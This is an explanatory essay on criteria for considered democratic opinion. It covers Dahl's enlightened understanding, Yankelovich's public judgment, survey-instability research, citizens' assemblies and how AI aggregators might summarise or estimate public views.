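# Enlightened understanding and public judgment as criteria for democratic input

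## Raw opinion, considered judgment and three meanings of reflection

In democratic theory and opinion research, a considered judgment is a view that a person has formed after learning about an issue and weighing the drawbacks of each option. Raw opinion is the answer the same person gives to a pollster without any preparation. Theorists and pollsters have long looked for tests to distinguish the two, because a government that acts on raw opinion may lose public support once people face the consequences. The best-known tests come from the political theorist Robert Dahl and the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich. Dahl's criterion of "enlightened understanding" requires that citizens have adequate and equal opportunities to find out which choice would best serve their interests. Yankelovich separated "mass opinion" from "public judgment", which people hold only when they accept the consequences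 of their views. The tests also matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because software can now collect, summarise and estimate the opinions of very large numbers of people.

A 2026 British poll shows the difficulty. In YouGov's *What are Britons willing to do to increase defence spending*, 56% of respondents wanted the government to spend more on defence, 6% wanted it to spend less and 23% wanted no change. YouGov then listed twelve ways of finding the money. Among those who wanted more spending, 57% rejected a rise in the basic rate of income tax, 47% rejected more borrowing, about four in five rejected taking money from the health service, and about three in four rejected taking it from schools. This group would accept higher taxes on the highest earners, cuts to out-of-work benefits, and less spending on renewable energy.

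A respondent who answered "increase" may have thought about the cost and accepted it. She may assume that richer people will pay, which is a coherent position. Or she may never have considered that spending more on the army could reduce her own take-home pay, and would change her answer if someone pointed this out. A minister who reads the 56% figure cannot tell which of these is true of her, or how many respondents fall into each group.

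Putting the cost into the question helps less than one might expect. In Ipsos' *Britons split on increased defence spending* (2026), 37% in May wanted an increase even if it meant extra borrowing, higher taxes or less money for other public services. The figure for the same question had been 48% in March, and by June it was back to 47%, according to Ipsos' *Defence becomes a greater public spending priority for Britons* (2026). So answers can swing by ten points in a month even when the question lists the costs, perhaps because events changed people's minds and perhaps because a list of costs is easy to overlook. Totals were steadier when the question mentioned an increase in "the taxes you personally pay". Ipsos (2026) recorded 49% against more defence spending in February 2025, 51% in March 2026 and 50% in May. But a total can stay steady while many people change their minds, if equal numbers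 move in each direction.

Some polls give respondents new information and then ask them the same question again. Early in 2025 KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, found that 62% of the public supported work requirements for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. When supporters heard that most people on Medicaid already work and that many would risk losing coverage because of the paperwork, total support fell to 32%. When they heard instead about the extra administration for state governments, it fell to 40%. KFF reported a similar drop after the paperwork argument in a June 2025 poll, from about two-thirds to 35%. In these figures only supporters heard the new arguments, so total support could only fall. Still, about half of the supporters in the first poll changed their view after a brief argument about paperwork, and fewer did so after the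 one about state administration.

### Converse and the non-attitude

The political scientist Philip Converse had raised a more radical possibility in 1964, that many respondents had no view to give up. He used a panel survey, in which University of Michigan interviewers asked the same Americans a set of policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The questions covered topics such as foreign aid, school desegregation and whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business.

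On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse also noticed that a person's answer in 1956 predicted their answer in 1960 about as well as their answer in 1958 did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the more recent answer should have been the better predictor.

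To explain this, he proposed that on any given question some people have a fixed opinion, which they repeat every time, and the rest have none and answer at random. If 30 people in 100 have a fixed opinion and the other 70 answer by tossing a coin, about 35 of the 70 will give the same answer twice by luck. Together with the 30, they make 65 in 100, which is Converse's thirteen in twenty, and more than half of these apparently consistent people have no opinion. After a third interview, 17 or 18 of the coin-tossers would still have given the same answer every time.

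If the model is right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 belongs to the random group, so the correlation between that person's answers in 1958 and 1960 should be zero (a correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer fixes the second). The people who did not switch include both those with steady opinions and those who happened to pick the same side twice at random, and for them the predicted correlation was 0.47. On the question about private business, Converse found a correlation of 0.004 for those who switched and 0.49 for those who did not. He had chosen that question because it was the most abstract and because little had happened in those years to change a real opinion about it. The other questions fitted the model less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had truly changed their minds.

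Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians have fought over for years. The empty answers such people gave became known as non-attitudes. He estimated that fewer than one person in five had a real opinion on the private-business question, but he thought the rest could still have opinions on other subjects. Someone indifferent to foreign aid, for example, might care about civil rights. People who had brought up a subject unprompted gave much steadier answers on it.

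Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied that the questions were to blame. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, treated each answer as a true opinion plus an error, where the error comes from vague questions and vague response categories. In the simplest case, where the opinion stays put, the answer in year *t* is

*x*ₜ = *p* + *u*ₜ

with *p* for the opinion and *u*ₜ for that year's error. If the errors are independent and equally large each time, the correlation between any two interviews is

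var(*p*) / (var(*p*) + var(*u*)),

where "var" is the variance, a measure of how widely something is spread. The years do not appear in this formula. The model therefore yields the same correlation for 1956 and 1960 as for 1958 and 1960, which is the pattern that had struck Converse, and it needs no coin-tossers to do so. When Achen estimated the errors and applied them to the data behind Converse's claim, nearly all of the inconsistency turned out to be error. He also pointed out that Converse had needed to reword the questions for congressional politicians, who found the simple versions hard to answer.

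The word "error" is a weak point in Achen's reply. His calculation separates a steady component from a fluctuating one, but it cannot show where the fluctuation comes from, since either a muddled question or a muddled respondent would produce it. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, complained that this kind of error makes up half or more of the variance in typical attitude questions and that nobody had explained what it consists of.

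Zaller and Feldman argued that most people are ambivalent about most issues and answer from whichever of their conflicting considerations come to mind at that moment. They cite a man whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about a government-guaranteed income. He thought that the rich mostly did not deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats", and he could not decide. Such a person has plenty of opinions but no settled way of weighing them, so the questionnaire can affect how he weighs them. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% would do so if they had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia. Converse had considered a similar explanation, in which people care a great deal about a question but are exactly torn, and had dismissed it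 as absurd for the private-business item, though it is much less absurd for taxes and defence.

More recent work has not settled the matter. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (2019), averaged several questions to reduce measurement error, then compared people who knew where the candidates stood with people who did not. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, the correlation between a person's economic views at the start and at the end was 0.88 among respondents who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none. Vague wording alone would not produce such a gap, and they concluded that most of the instability lies in the opinions themselves. They estimated that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Stability is an imperfect test of judgment,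 though, because some of these people may simply have learned their party's position and repeated it for years without weighing it.

In the working paper *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) trace much of the instability in survey answers to what they call intrinsic human stochasticity, meaning that people with real preferences still choose partly at random. They gave people the same choice between two options twice in one survey, with other questions in between so that respondents would not notice the repetition. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. Better wording of four questions from a major American election survey made no statistically significant difference. If someone picks the first option with probability *p* each time, the chance of two different answers is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The evidence comes mostly from choices between options with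 several listed attributes, often candidates, so it bears less directly on a plain question about tax.

The formula does make the decision-maker's problem precise. If each person leans firmly towards one answer and gives it 87% of the time, about 23% of people will change their answer when asked again. The same share will change if 54% of people never waver and 46% pick between the two answers at random. A pollster who asks the same question twice cannot tell these publics apart, and most polls ask only once.

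The explanations also call for different remedies. A vague question needs rewriting, and random slips will average out if researchers repeat the question or use a large sample. Neither remedy would much help the man in Hochschild's interview, who needs time to decide what matters more to him, or Converse's coin-tosser, who has not yet formed a view.

### What an AI aggregator might do

An AI aggregator is a system that collects or infers many people's views and combines them into an input to a collective decision. The term covers at least three activities, and the instability of opinion affects them in different ways.

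A language model can count stated views. For example, a government might ask the public to write in about defence and taxes, and a model might sort forty thousand replies by position and report how many people took each one. Even a perfect count would reproduce whatever was in the replies, including the views of people who had not thought about the cost. In the imaginary public of 30 steady people and 70 coin-tossers, most of the views counted would be the results of coin tosses.

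The system can help people form views. It might tell a person how much a given tax rise would bring in and what it would cost her, present the best objection to her first answer, and let her revise that answer before counting it. She still states the final view herself. But someone has to choose the facts and the objections, and the KFF polls suggest how much that choice can affect people's views.

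A model can estimate how a person would answer a question she never saw, using her other answers or those of people who resemble her. It can try to predict what she would say if a pollster called this evening, or what she would say after studying the matter. A system that does well at the first may do badly at the second. The second is also much harder to check, because for most people there is no answer given after study to compare the prediction with.

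One system may do all three, for example by surveying ten thousand people, discussing the issue with five hundred of them and extrapolating to the whole country. Anyone who receives the result would then need to know which part came from which activity.

### One citizen and one tax question

What people think "on reflection" can also mean several things. Suppose Joan has told a pollster that Britain should spend more on defence. The government now wants to know whether she would accept an extra penny on the basic rate of income tax to pay for it, which would cost her about £170 a year.

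Joan has an *opportunity for reflection* if she has a real chance to learn about the options and weigh them. For example, her council might send her a clear account of the costs, hold a meeting where she can question people on both sides, and pay for childcare that evening. She has the opportunity even if she stays at home and watches television instead. A leaflet that she cannot read, or a meeting during her night shift, would not give her one.

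*Actual reflection* is the learning and weighing that Joan actually does. She goes to the meeting, works out what she would pay, thinks about her mother's wait for a hip operation, and comes to a view, which may be the one she started with. She could also have reflected at home, without the council's help.

*Counterfactual reflection* is learning and weighing that a person never did, with the result estimated by someone else. Joan never studies the question. An analyst or an AI aggregator finds that most people of her age, income and politics who did study it turned against the tax, and concludes that Joan would have too. It may be right, but Joan contributed only some facts about herself and may not know that the estimate exists.

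The phrase "reflection that could have happened" is ambiguous because it fits both the first and the third of these meanings. It can mean that Joan had the opportunity to think the question through, being both free and able to do so, or that someone has estimated where her thinking would have led. Either can be true without the other. If Joan ignores the council's meeting and nobody models her views, she had the opportunity, but no one knows what she would have concluded. If she works two jobs and never hears of the meeting, she had no opportunity, but a model may still estimate her conclusion with high confidence.

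The two claims also need different evidence. Evidence that Joan had an opportunity to reflect would cover what information reached her, in what language, and how much time she had. Estimating what she would have concluded requires evidence about how she, or people like her, respond to information and argument. It also requires specifying the reflection, since an evening on the threat from Russia might lead her to a different answer from an evening on hospital waiting lists. If Jenke and King are right about human randomness, the same evening might not lead her to the same answer twice, so the estimate should be a probability. An official who claims that the public "could have reflected" on a tax may have either kind of evidence, but a well-attended programme of public meetings does not show what the people who stayed away would have decided.

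## Dahl's criterion of enlightened understanding

Enlightened understanding is one of five criteria that Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, proposed for democratic decision-making in any association whose members treat one another as political equals, whether a club or a state. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) gives the five roughly as follows.

- Effective participation: before the association adopts a policy, all members have equal and effective opportunities to tell the others what they think it should be.
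- Voting equality: every member has an equal and effective opportunity to vote, and all votes count equally.
- Enlightened understanding: each member has equal and effective opportunities, within reasonable limits of time, to learn about the relevant alternative policies and their likely consequences.
- Control of the agenda: only the members decide which matters come up for decision, and how.
- Inclusion: all adult permanent residents, or at least most of them, have the rights that the other four criteria imply.

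Dahl thought that no state had ever fully met these criteria or was likely to. He meant them as standards for judging and improving real governments.

### Three wordings

Dahl changed his account of enlightened understanding over twenty years. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, quotes an early version from the 1979 essay "Procedural Democracy". O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, use the version on page 112 of Dahl's *Democracy and its critics* (1989) to assess Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue before answering a survey.

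| Year | Kind of opportunity | What the citizen can use it for | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | adequate and equal | discovering and validating her own preferences on the matter | the time permitted by the need for a decision |
| 1989 | adequate and equal | discovering and validating the choice that would best serve her interests | the time permitted by the need for a decision |
| 1998 | equal and effective | learning about the relevant alternative policies and their likely consequences | reasonable limits |

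The change from preferences to interests means citizens can be wrong in more ways. Joan, who has to decide about an extra penny of income tax for defence, may know that she would prefer not to pay it but still be mistaken about her interests. If the government takes the money from the health service instead, her mother may wait longer for a hip operation.

The 1998 wording mentions neither preferences nor interests. This makes it easier to check, because an observer can find out whether Joan received accurate information about the tax without asking what is good for her. But a person can know the consequences of every option and still not know which consequences matter most to her. The man in Hochschild's interview, who resented both undeserved wealth and "welfare cheats", had this problem. The 1979 essay addressed it better, since according to Krouse, Dahl wanted citizens to have opportunities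 to understand themselves and other people as well as means and ends. Dahl may not have changed his mind by 1998, since *On Democracy* is a short primer, and its explanation of the criterion returns to the word "adequate" and mentions discussion and deliberation.

### What the criterion requires

Equal opportunities can still be inadequate. If Joan's council sends every household the same unreadable forty-page document, nobody has an advantage, but nobody learns much either. Opportunities can also be adequate but unequal, for example if everyone receives a clear account of the tax but Treasury officials also brief local business owners privately.

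Equal opportunities do not require identical materials. Dahl (1987), in *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, imagined a public information service on interactive television. It would present each issue at several levels of difficulty, using speech, dialogue, pictures and cartoons. A citizen who found one presentation too hard could switch to another.

The criterion includes a time limit because decisions cannot wait until everyone has finished learning. A government may have days to decide whether to close schools in an epidemic but years to reform pensions. A government can exploit the limit by inventing a deadline that cuts short everyone's opportunity to learn. Citizens who control the agenda have some protection against this because they can postpone the vote.

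Dahl requires only the opportunity for reflection, so the process has not failed Joan if she ignores the council's meeting. A stricter rule, under which only people who understood an issue could vote on it, would need someone to examine the voters. It would also exclude many of the adults whom the inclusion criterion protects. But a country could satisfy Dahl's criterion even if nobody learned anything. Its citizens could all have excellent briefing materials and still answer at random, like Converse's coin-tossers. The criterion is therefore a test of institutions, and meeting it does not show that any particular answer to a pollster is a considered judgment.

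### How much is adequate?

None of the three wordings sets a threshold for "adequate", so a government and its critics could disagree about whether any effort to inform citizens, from a leaflet to a programme of public meetings, meets the standard. A citizen might need to know an enormous amount. O'Flynn and Sood list the facts on all sides, the evidence that each option would work, its effects on oneself and others, other people's preferences and reasons, and the opportunities a society gives up by choosing one policy over another. They note that thousands of facts can be relevant to a single law.

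Dahl came closest to setting a threshold in the 1987 essay, where he wrote that citizens are adequately enlightened if they can answer questions like these: Which problems need government action? What are the main alternatives, what would each probably lead to, and how likely is that? Given the answers and my own values, how do I rank the alternatives? Which decisions can I safely leave to others, to whom, and on what terms? The question about delegation makes the standard considerably easier to meet, because a citizen need not master military procurement if she can tell whom to trust with it. Dahl was aiming at more than opportunity here, since citizens should be *able* to answer these questions, but he did not specify how well they must answer them.

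The criterion can rank processes without a threshold for what counts as "adequate." Dahl's *and a Response*, a 1979 answer to the political theorist Philip Green in the magazine *Dissent*, describes his criteria as ideal standards by which people can judge one process to be more democratic than another. For example, a council that holds a weekday evening meeting and adds a weekend session for people who work nights does better than one that holds only the evening meeting.

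The reply works less well when a process does better in one respect and worse in another. Suppose one council spends its budget on a week of study for two hundred residents, and another spends the same amount on a ten-minute video for everyone. The week of study gives a few people a much better opportunity, while the video is more equal, and Dahl doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. Ranking processes also cannot establish whether a particular referendum was good enough for its result to stand. That would require a minimum standard, and Dahl's criterion about the agenda suggests that the citizens should set it.

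### Why political equality requires it

In *On Democracy* Dahl imagines a new association whose members regard themselves as equally qualified to govern and refuse to hand their important decisions to the ablest few. Dahl holds that they are equally qualified, provided they have adequate chances to learn about the issues. The criterion of enlightened understanding is meant to secure those chances for every member. This is his answer to a sceptic who might ask why equally qualified people need any help with understanding, or why people who are not equally qualified should govern as equals.

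The criterion rests on a moral principle that Dahl calls intrinsic equality, which holds that each person's good matters equally. The principle does not lead to democracy by itself, since a wise king could also give everyone's good the same weight. As Krouse explains, Dahl filled this gap in 1979 by placing the burden of proof on anyone who claims that some adults are worse than others at judging their own interests. That claim would be easy to prove if people were ignorant. If Joan had no way of finding out what the tax would pay for, a Treasury economist could plausibly claim to know her interests better than she does. The economist's claim becomes weaker once she has a proper chance to find out.

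This argument supports adequate opportunities more directly than equal ones. Joan may have learned enough to judge for herself even if her neighbour could have learned more. Equal opportunities probably matter because a neighbour who understands the options better can argue for his side more effectively, so unequal chances to learn lead to unequal influence.

### Opportunities and interests

Dahl's definition of interests differs from his criterion of enlightened understanding. In *Democracy and its critics* (around p. 180), he takes a person's interest to be whatever that person would choose with the fullest attainable understanding of the results of the choice and of its main alternatives. This definition is counterfactual, so Joan's interest in the tax question depends on what she would choose with an understanding she will probably never reach.

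The definition and the criterion are compatible because the definition describes what Joan is trying to find out, while the criterion describes the help a democracy owes her in finding it out. Without some definition of this kind, it would be hard to explain how a sincere voter could be mistaken about her own interests.

The word "attainable" is ambiguous, however, and both meanings cause problems. If it means attainable by Joan, with her schooling and her working hours in the weeks before the vote, then a good opportunity might well lead her to her interest. But her interest would then change whenever she lost a free evening, which is absurd. If it means attainable by anyone with unlimited time, her interest stays the same, but no realistic opportunity would let her discover it with confidence. An outsider with better information might have a more accurate idea of it than she does. Dahl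 seems to need this more demanding meaning, because if a person's interest shifted with her timetable, it could not be used to show that she had made a mistake.

There may also be no single choice that Joan would make with full understanding, because some outcomes are hard to understand without living through them, and living through them changes people. Someone who has nursed a parent for three years may weigh health spending differently from someone who has not, and neither can fully adopt the other's point of view.

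If Joan votes after a good opportunity to learn, her vote is therefore some evidence of her interests, though far from proof. A government that calculated her interests without giving her a chance to learn would fail Dahl's criterion, even if its calculation was right.

### Guardians and machines

If an outsider can know Joan's interests better than she does, one might argue that the outsider should govern. Dahl called rule by those who know best "guardianship" and regarded it as democracy's oldest rival. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he described the guardians as an elite with the moral knowledge to understand the public good, the practical knowledge to achieve it, and the virtue to pursue it.

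Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, sets out some of Dahl's objections to rule by an elite. An elite that knew the moral truth might not act on it unless the people controlled it, and only the people can determine who belongs to the elite. Shaveko is not convinced by these objections. He argues that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of, and he questions universal suffrage on these grounds. But differences in skill can also be a reason to delegate decisions to experts, which Dahl accepted. Delegation leaves citizens with the power to choose and replace the experts.

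Dahl was writing about human guardians, but one could also imagine a machine that estimated what each citizen would choose about the defence tax if they fully understood the issue, and then set the rate accordingly.

Doubts that anyone has superior moral knowledge would have less force against this machine than against a philosopher-king. On Dahl's definition, Joan's interest depends on what Joan would choose, so the machine could largely identify it with accurate psychology. A moral question would remain after the machine had identified each person's interests. The tax would be in some people's interests and not in others', and the definition provides no way to weigh £170 from Joan against better equipment for a soldier.

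Dahl's worry about virtue would also apply to the people in charge of a machine. The machine has no relatives to favor, but the company that trains it and the ministry that runs it may have their own reasons to prefer one answer. The public would need to control both, as it would human guardians.

It would also be hard to check the machine's estimates. That would require comparing them with choices people made with the fullest attainable understanding, and nobody has observed such a choice. The closest substitute is what people conclude after a good deal of study. Trust in the machine would then depend on citizens' considered judgments, which makes it awkward to use the machine to overrule those judgments.

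In *Making truth safe for democracy*, the philosopher David Estlund separates three claims behind the idea that the wise should rule: that political claims can be true or false, that a few people know the truth much better than the rest, and that their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power. A machine that estimated people's interests accurately would show only that something can know those interests better than the people themselves do, and it would take another argument to show that the machine should rule.

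Krouse thought in 1982 that Dahl was vulnerable because, if understanding matters only for helping people get what they want, a more competent system with less participation could in principle do better than democracy. John Stuart Mill, whom Krouse cites, had a firmer answer, which was that even a perfectly wise and benevolent despot would leave the people passive, with no chance to develop their own minds.

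Dahl had moved closer to Mill by 1998, when he argued in *On Democracy* that only democracy gives people the greatest possible scope to live under laws of their own choosing and to act as morally responsible persons. He also thought that democracy does more for human development than any feasible alternative, though he called this plausible but unproved. To be morally responsible, in his account, people must reflect on the alternatives and their consequences before they decide, and he admitted that most people fall short of this most of the time. Joan would have to do this reflecting herself, because no machine could do it for her. But Dahl included this requirement in his explanation of why democracy is valuable, not in the criterion of enlightened understanding.

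These objections apply to a machine that decides, but one that only advises is much easier to reconcile with Dahl's view. If Joan can see its estimate, ask how the machine reached it and vote the other way, the machine may even be one of the learning opportunities the criterion requires.

### The minipopulus

Dahl proposed a way to find out what an informed public would want. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, trace the proposal to a book he published in 1970, and he described it in more detail in the 1987 essay and in *Democracy and its critics*. A "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly selected citizens would spend a year on one major issue, meeting by telecommunications. It would have a staff and an advisory committee of scholars, and it could hold hearings and commission research. A separate minipopulus could decide which issues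 belonged on the agenda. At the end of the year, the members would rank the main policy options. They would not make laws, but officials who disagreed with them would have to explain why.

Dahl claimed that the ranking would represent what the public would prefer if it were as well informed as the members had become. Only the members would actually reflect. Dahl was therefore willing to let their reflection stand in for the public's, provided that the result was only advice.

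An assembly of a thousand randomly chosen people can accurately represent the views people bring to it. If 60% of the public support a policy, the share of members who support it will usually be within about three percentage points of that. Most real assemblies are far smaller. Spada and Peixoto found a median of 40 participants in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the margin for a sample of 40 is about 15 points.

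After a year of discussion the arithmetic changes, because the members have influenced one another. Spada and Peixoto compare a minipublic to a single treatment group in an experiment, where the researchers would need several groups to learn what the treatment usually does. A standard formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that *n* members took part in the same discussion, and that this gives any two members' final views a correlation of *r*. Together they provide as much information about the public's informed view as

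*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

people who had reflected separately. With a thousand members and a correlation of only 0.05, a figure chosen for illustration, the answer is about 20 people. One persuasive member or one biased adviser might be enough to cause a correlation of that size. Several minipopuluses working separately on the same issue would reveal the problem, if their rankings differed. Dahl did want several at once, but he gave each of them a different issue.

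Dahl was more worried about the scholars. A commission of experts would describe the alternatives to the public and estimate their consequences, and he admitted he feared that he had reintroduced guardianship. In his plan for the United States, professional associations would appoint the commissions so that the government could not, and citizens could report anything a commission had left out. If enough of them raised the same concern, the commission would have to address it. An AI system that informs citizens raises the same worry, because someone has to decide which alternatives and consequences it presents.

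The minipopulus could not give most people the opportunity that Dahl's criterion requires. In a country of 50 million adults with ten minipopuluses a year, a person eligible for sixty years would have about a 1 in 80 chance of serving. Everyone else would depend on the television service and on whatever public debate the minipopulus prompted. They could read its ranking before voting and could vote against it.

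## Yankelovich's account of public judgment and the American health-care debate

Dahl's criterion concerns citizens' opportunities to learn about an issue. Yankelovich wanted to assess the opinions they end up with, whatever their opportunities had been. In *Coming to Public Judgment* (1991), he proposed three tests to distinguish public judgment, which passes them, from mass opinion.

- Stability: the person gives the same answer again when nothing relevant has changed.
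- Consistency: her views on the issue do not contradict one another.
- Acceptance of the consequences: she knows what her preferred policy would cost or require, and she still wants it.

Yankelovich (2004), in *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice*, restated these as three flaws of raw opinion and explained why pollsters should care about them. When two polls each report 70% support, one may reflect firm views, with a true figure between 67% and 73%, while the other may reflect views so soft that support would collapse under a few questions. He averaged 17 polls on President Bill Clinton's health-care plan and found 71% support, which fell to 34% as people began to realise the plan had costs and drawbacks.

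An opinion can pass one test and fail another. If a man answers "increase" in every poll on defence spending for ten years, his opinion is stable, even if he has never thought about how to pay for the increase. If he also rejects all twelve ways of paying that YouGov listed, his opinions are inconsistent, unless he favours one that wasn't listed. Choosing higher taxes on the rich would remove the contradiction, but he would still have accepted no cost to himself.

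This kind of consistency is less demanding than the kind Converse wanted. As Yankelovich understood him, Converse's ideal citizen had a coherent ideology and more or less deduced his positions from it. Yankelovich thought this perfectly described the neoconservatives, and he believed their ideology had left very bright people unable to perceive reality. He therefore could not treat consistency as proof of judgment.

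### Why more information is not enough

Journalists and experts often assume that people with off-the-cuff opinions will arrive at a judgment if they receive information, an assumption Yankelovich called the "expert information" model. Managing Wholes, a website that summarises his argument, lists several assumptions he considered false, including that the public interprets information as experts do and that experts know what information the public needs.

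Yankelovich thought much of the difficulty is emotional and moral. A woman may know what another month of intensive care would cost an insurer and how little it would probably achieve, and still not know whether insurers should have to pay for it. She has to decide how much a month of life is worth when the money could help someone else, and she can't settle that by learning more about the treatment.

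By 2004 Yankelovich was calling the role of information secondary, which is a stronger claim than his own examples support. His 1992 *Fortune* article, *How Public Opinion Really Works*, reported that Americans thought they paid directly for 70% to 80% of their health insurance, when they paid 20% to 30%. Correcting this factual error might change some people's views at once. KFF's polls on Medicaid work requirements also suggest that a little information can matter a great deal. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people who have all the facts may still have to choose between things they value.

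### The seven stages

In the *Fortune* article, Yankelovich divided the path from mass opinion to public judgment into seven stages. He used health care, a major issue in that year's presidential campaign, as his example.

| Part of the process | Stage | American health care in 1992, as Yankelovich saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness raising | 1. Dawning awareness | Most people knew that costs were soaring and that millions had no insurance. They blamed greed and waste. |
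| Consciousness raising | 2. Greater urgency | 79% thought the system was in crisis, and many feared losing their insurance along with their jobs. |
| Working through | 3. Discovering the choices | People had begun to notice four options: limits on malpractice damages, incentives for prevention, managed-care plans, and shopping around for care. |
| Working through | 4. Wishful thinking | Most of the resistance was still to come, because voters had not yet focused on the hard choices. |
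| Working through | 5. Weighing the choices | Almost nobody had got this far, though more older Americans were questioning heroic measures at the end of life. |
| Resolution | 6. Taking a stand intellectually | No part of the issue had reached this stage. |
| Resolution | 7. Making a responsible judgment morally and emotionally | No part of the issue had reached this stage. |

Different groups do different parts of this work. The media are good at consciousness raising, and leaders and experts usually formulate the choices, which are often not the best ones available. But Yankelovich wrote that the public must weigh the choices for itself, and he thought there were no shortcuts.

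In the article, Yankelovich cited polls to show how early Americans were in the process of reaching public judgment. Polls put support for "national health insurance" at 77%, and he wrote that any political leader who believed this number was deluding himself. In a Harris poll, 91% agreed that everyone should have a right to care as good as a millionaire gets. In another result he cited, 71% thought insurance should pay for any treatment that saves lives, even at a cost of $1 million per life. The last two questions did not mention where the money would come from.

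People resist trade-offs partly because they dislike giving things up, but Yankelovich put more weight on their exclusion from decisions. He thought people would willingly make sacrifices only if they understood the need for them and had some say in their form. He also warned that agreeing to a modest tax rise in a survey is very different from accepting one in reality. This makes the test of consequences hard to apply, because a pollster can usually observe only what people say they would accept.

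The clearest sign of people weighing choices came from older Americans. Surveys by Yankelovich's firm found that the share of them who doubted that doctors should do everything possible for as long as possible had risen from 40% to 64% over five years. The rest of the public had hardly begun to discuss the question. Public opinion on health care was therefore at different stages depending on the topic and the age group. The stages of wishful thinking and weighing choices also overlap, because people can think a choice through while still resisting it.

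Resolution has three parts, and people may complete one without the others.

Intellectual resolution means clearing up vague ideas, reconciling inconsistencies, learning the relevant facts and understanding the full consequences of each choice. If Joan works out what the extra penny on income tax would cost her, compares it with the alternatives and decides it is the least bad way to pay for defence, she has resolved the question intellectually.

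She may still resent the tax when she sees her payslip. Emotional resolution requires people to face their mixed feelings, adjust to unwelcome realities and stop putting off the decision. Yankelovich's example was free speech, which Americans support in principle but may be ready to restrict when somebody burns a flag.

Moral resolution concerns the conflict between a person's own needs and her ethical commitments. Joan's first impulse might be to make sure that somebody else pays. Yankelovich believed that people who have time to reflect, particularly if society supports them morally, will struggle to do the right thing and often succeed, but he offered no poll results to support this claim.

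He also had a fairly definite idea of where moral resolution would take Americans on health care. They would have to rethink their belief that complete care is an inalienable right, and after many years and crises they might accept the need to ration it. But suppose a voter studies the costs, agrees to pay much higher taxes, and still thinks everyone has a right to complete care. Her view can pass all three tests. If she still hasn't reached the last stage, then reaching it requires both judgment and agreement with Yankelovich about rationing.

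### The Medicare catastrophic-care law

Yankelovich's main evidence that politicians misread polls was a 1988 law on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that covers older Americans. Surveys had found that 69% of older Americans were deeply concerned about the cost of catastrophic illness and supported a programme to deal with it. According to Yankelovich, legislators inferred that they would also accept the higher Medicare premiums needed to pay for one. Congress enacted the law on July 1, 1988 and repealed it on December 13, 1989, according to the notes to the United States Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

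He described the law as a $2,000 cap on what patients would pay for catastrophic hospital care. The Social Security Administration's *Premiums in Effect for 1989* (1990) lists a broader set of changes: additional long-term hospital benefits from 1989, a yearly cap on Medicare Part B expenses from 1990, and drug benefits in full effect from 1991. The yearly cap did not apply to hospital costs, because Part B covers doctors' bills.

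The beneficiaries were to pay for all of this. About two-thirds of the money would come from an income-tax surcharge of $22 to $800 a year for a single person, or up to $1,600 for a couple (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The rest would come from a flat premium of $4 a month. The surcharge set off protests across the country, and anger about it outweighed any enthusiasm for the largest expansion of benefits since Medicare began in 1965.

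On Yankelovich's account, older people wanted the benefits without facing the cost, and changed their minds when the cost became clear. But some opponents may have understood the law and judged it a bad bargain. The Heritage Foundation's *The Last Time Congress Reformed Health Care* argues that many already had the benefits through private retirement plans, while others faced a surcharge far greater than the value of anything they would gain. In *Dealing with the Protests Over the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, the same conservative think tank complained that Congress had left out what it thought the elderly needed most, protection against the cost of long-term care.

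A retired engineer's former employer might already have covered his doctors' bills and prescriptions. He could have told a pollster that he worried about catastrophic illness and wanted the government to act, and then opposed a law that charged him $800 for cover he already had. Those views are consistent, and his opposition might pass all three of Yankelovich's tests. Achen would probably blame the wording of the poll question, since "a program" could mean almost anything.

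The distribution of costs complicates both stories. Moon (1990), in *The Rise and Fall of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, calculated that the 70% of enrollees with the lowest incomes would have paid less out of pocket overall, and the rest would have paid more. If every enrollee had known this and voted only on personal finances, the law would have survived easily. So either many people who stood to gain misunderstood it, or they objected for other reasons, or the minority who stood to lose did most of the protesting. Timing may also have mattered, because the surcharge applied to income tax for 1989, before the cap on doctors' bills or the full drug benefits had begun.

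On any of these explanations, Congress could not tell from the 69% figure whether older people would pay this particular charge for these benefits. This supports Yankelovich's warning about polls. It is weaker evidence for his theory of stages, because the repeal does not show whether the opponents were stuck in wishful thinking or had thought the matter through.

### The mushiness index

In 1981, a decade before the book, his firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White published the "mushiness index", intended to help pollsters tell firm opinions from soft ones. Yankelovich credited the term to the editor of *Time* magazine. Branding Strategy Insider's *The Formula For Scrutinizing Brand Survey Data*, by a former head of the firm, describes a two-year, multimillion-dollar project funded by *Time*. Anyone could use the results for free, but the index never became standard practice.

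The index adds four questions to an ordinary opinion question. According to the summary in Faunalytics' *Overcoming The Illusion Of Public Opinion*, they ask whether the issue affects the respondent personally, whether she feels she has enough information about it, how often she discusses it with family and friends, and how firm her position is. Her answers indicate how volatile her opinion is likely to be. If 70% of respondents supported a policy, a newspaper could then report how much of that support was firm. Pollsters could now use software to ask every respondent the extra questions at little cost.

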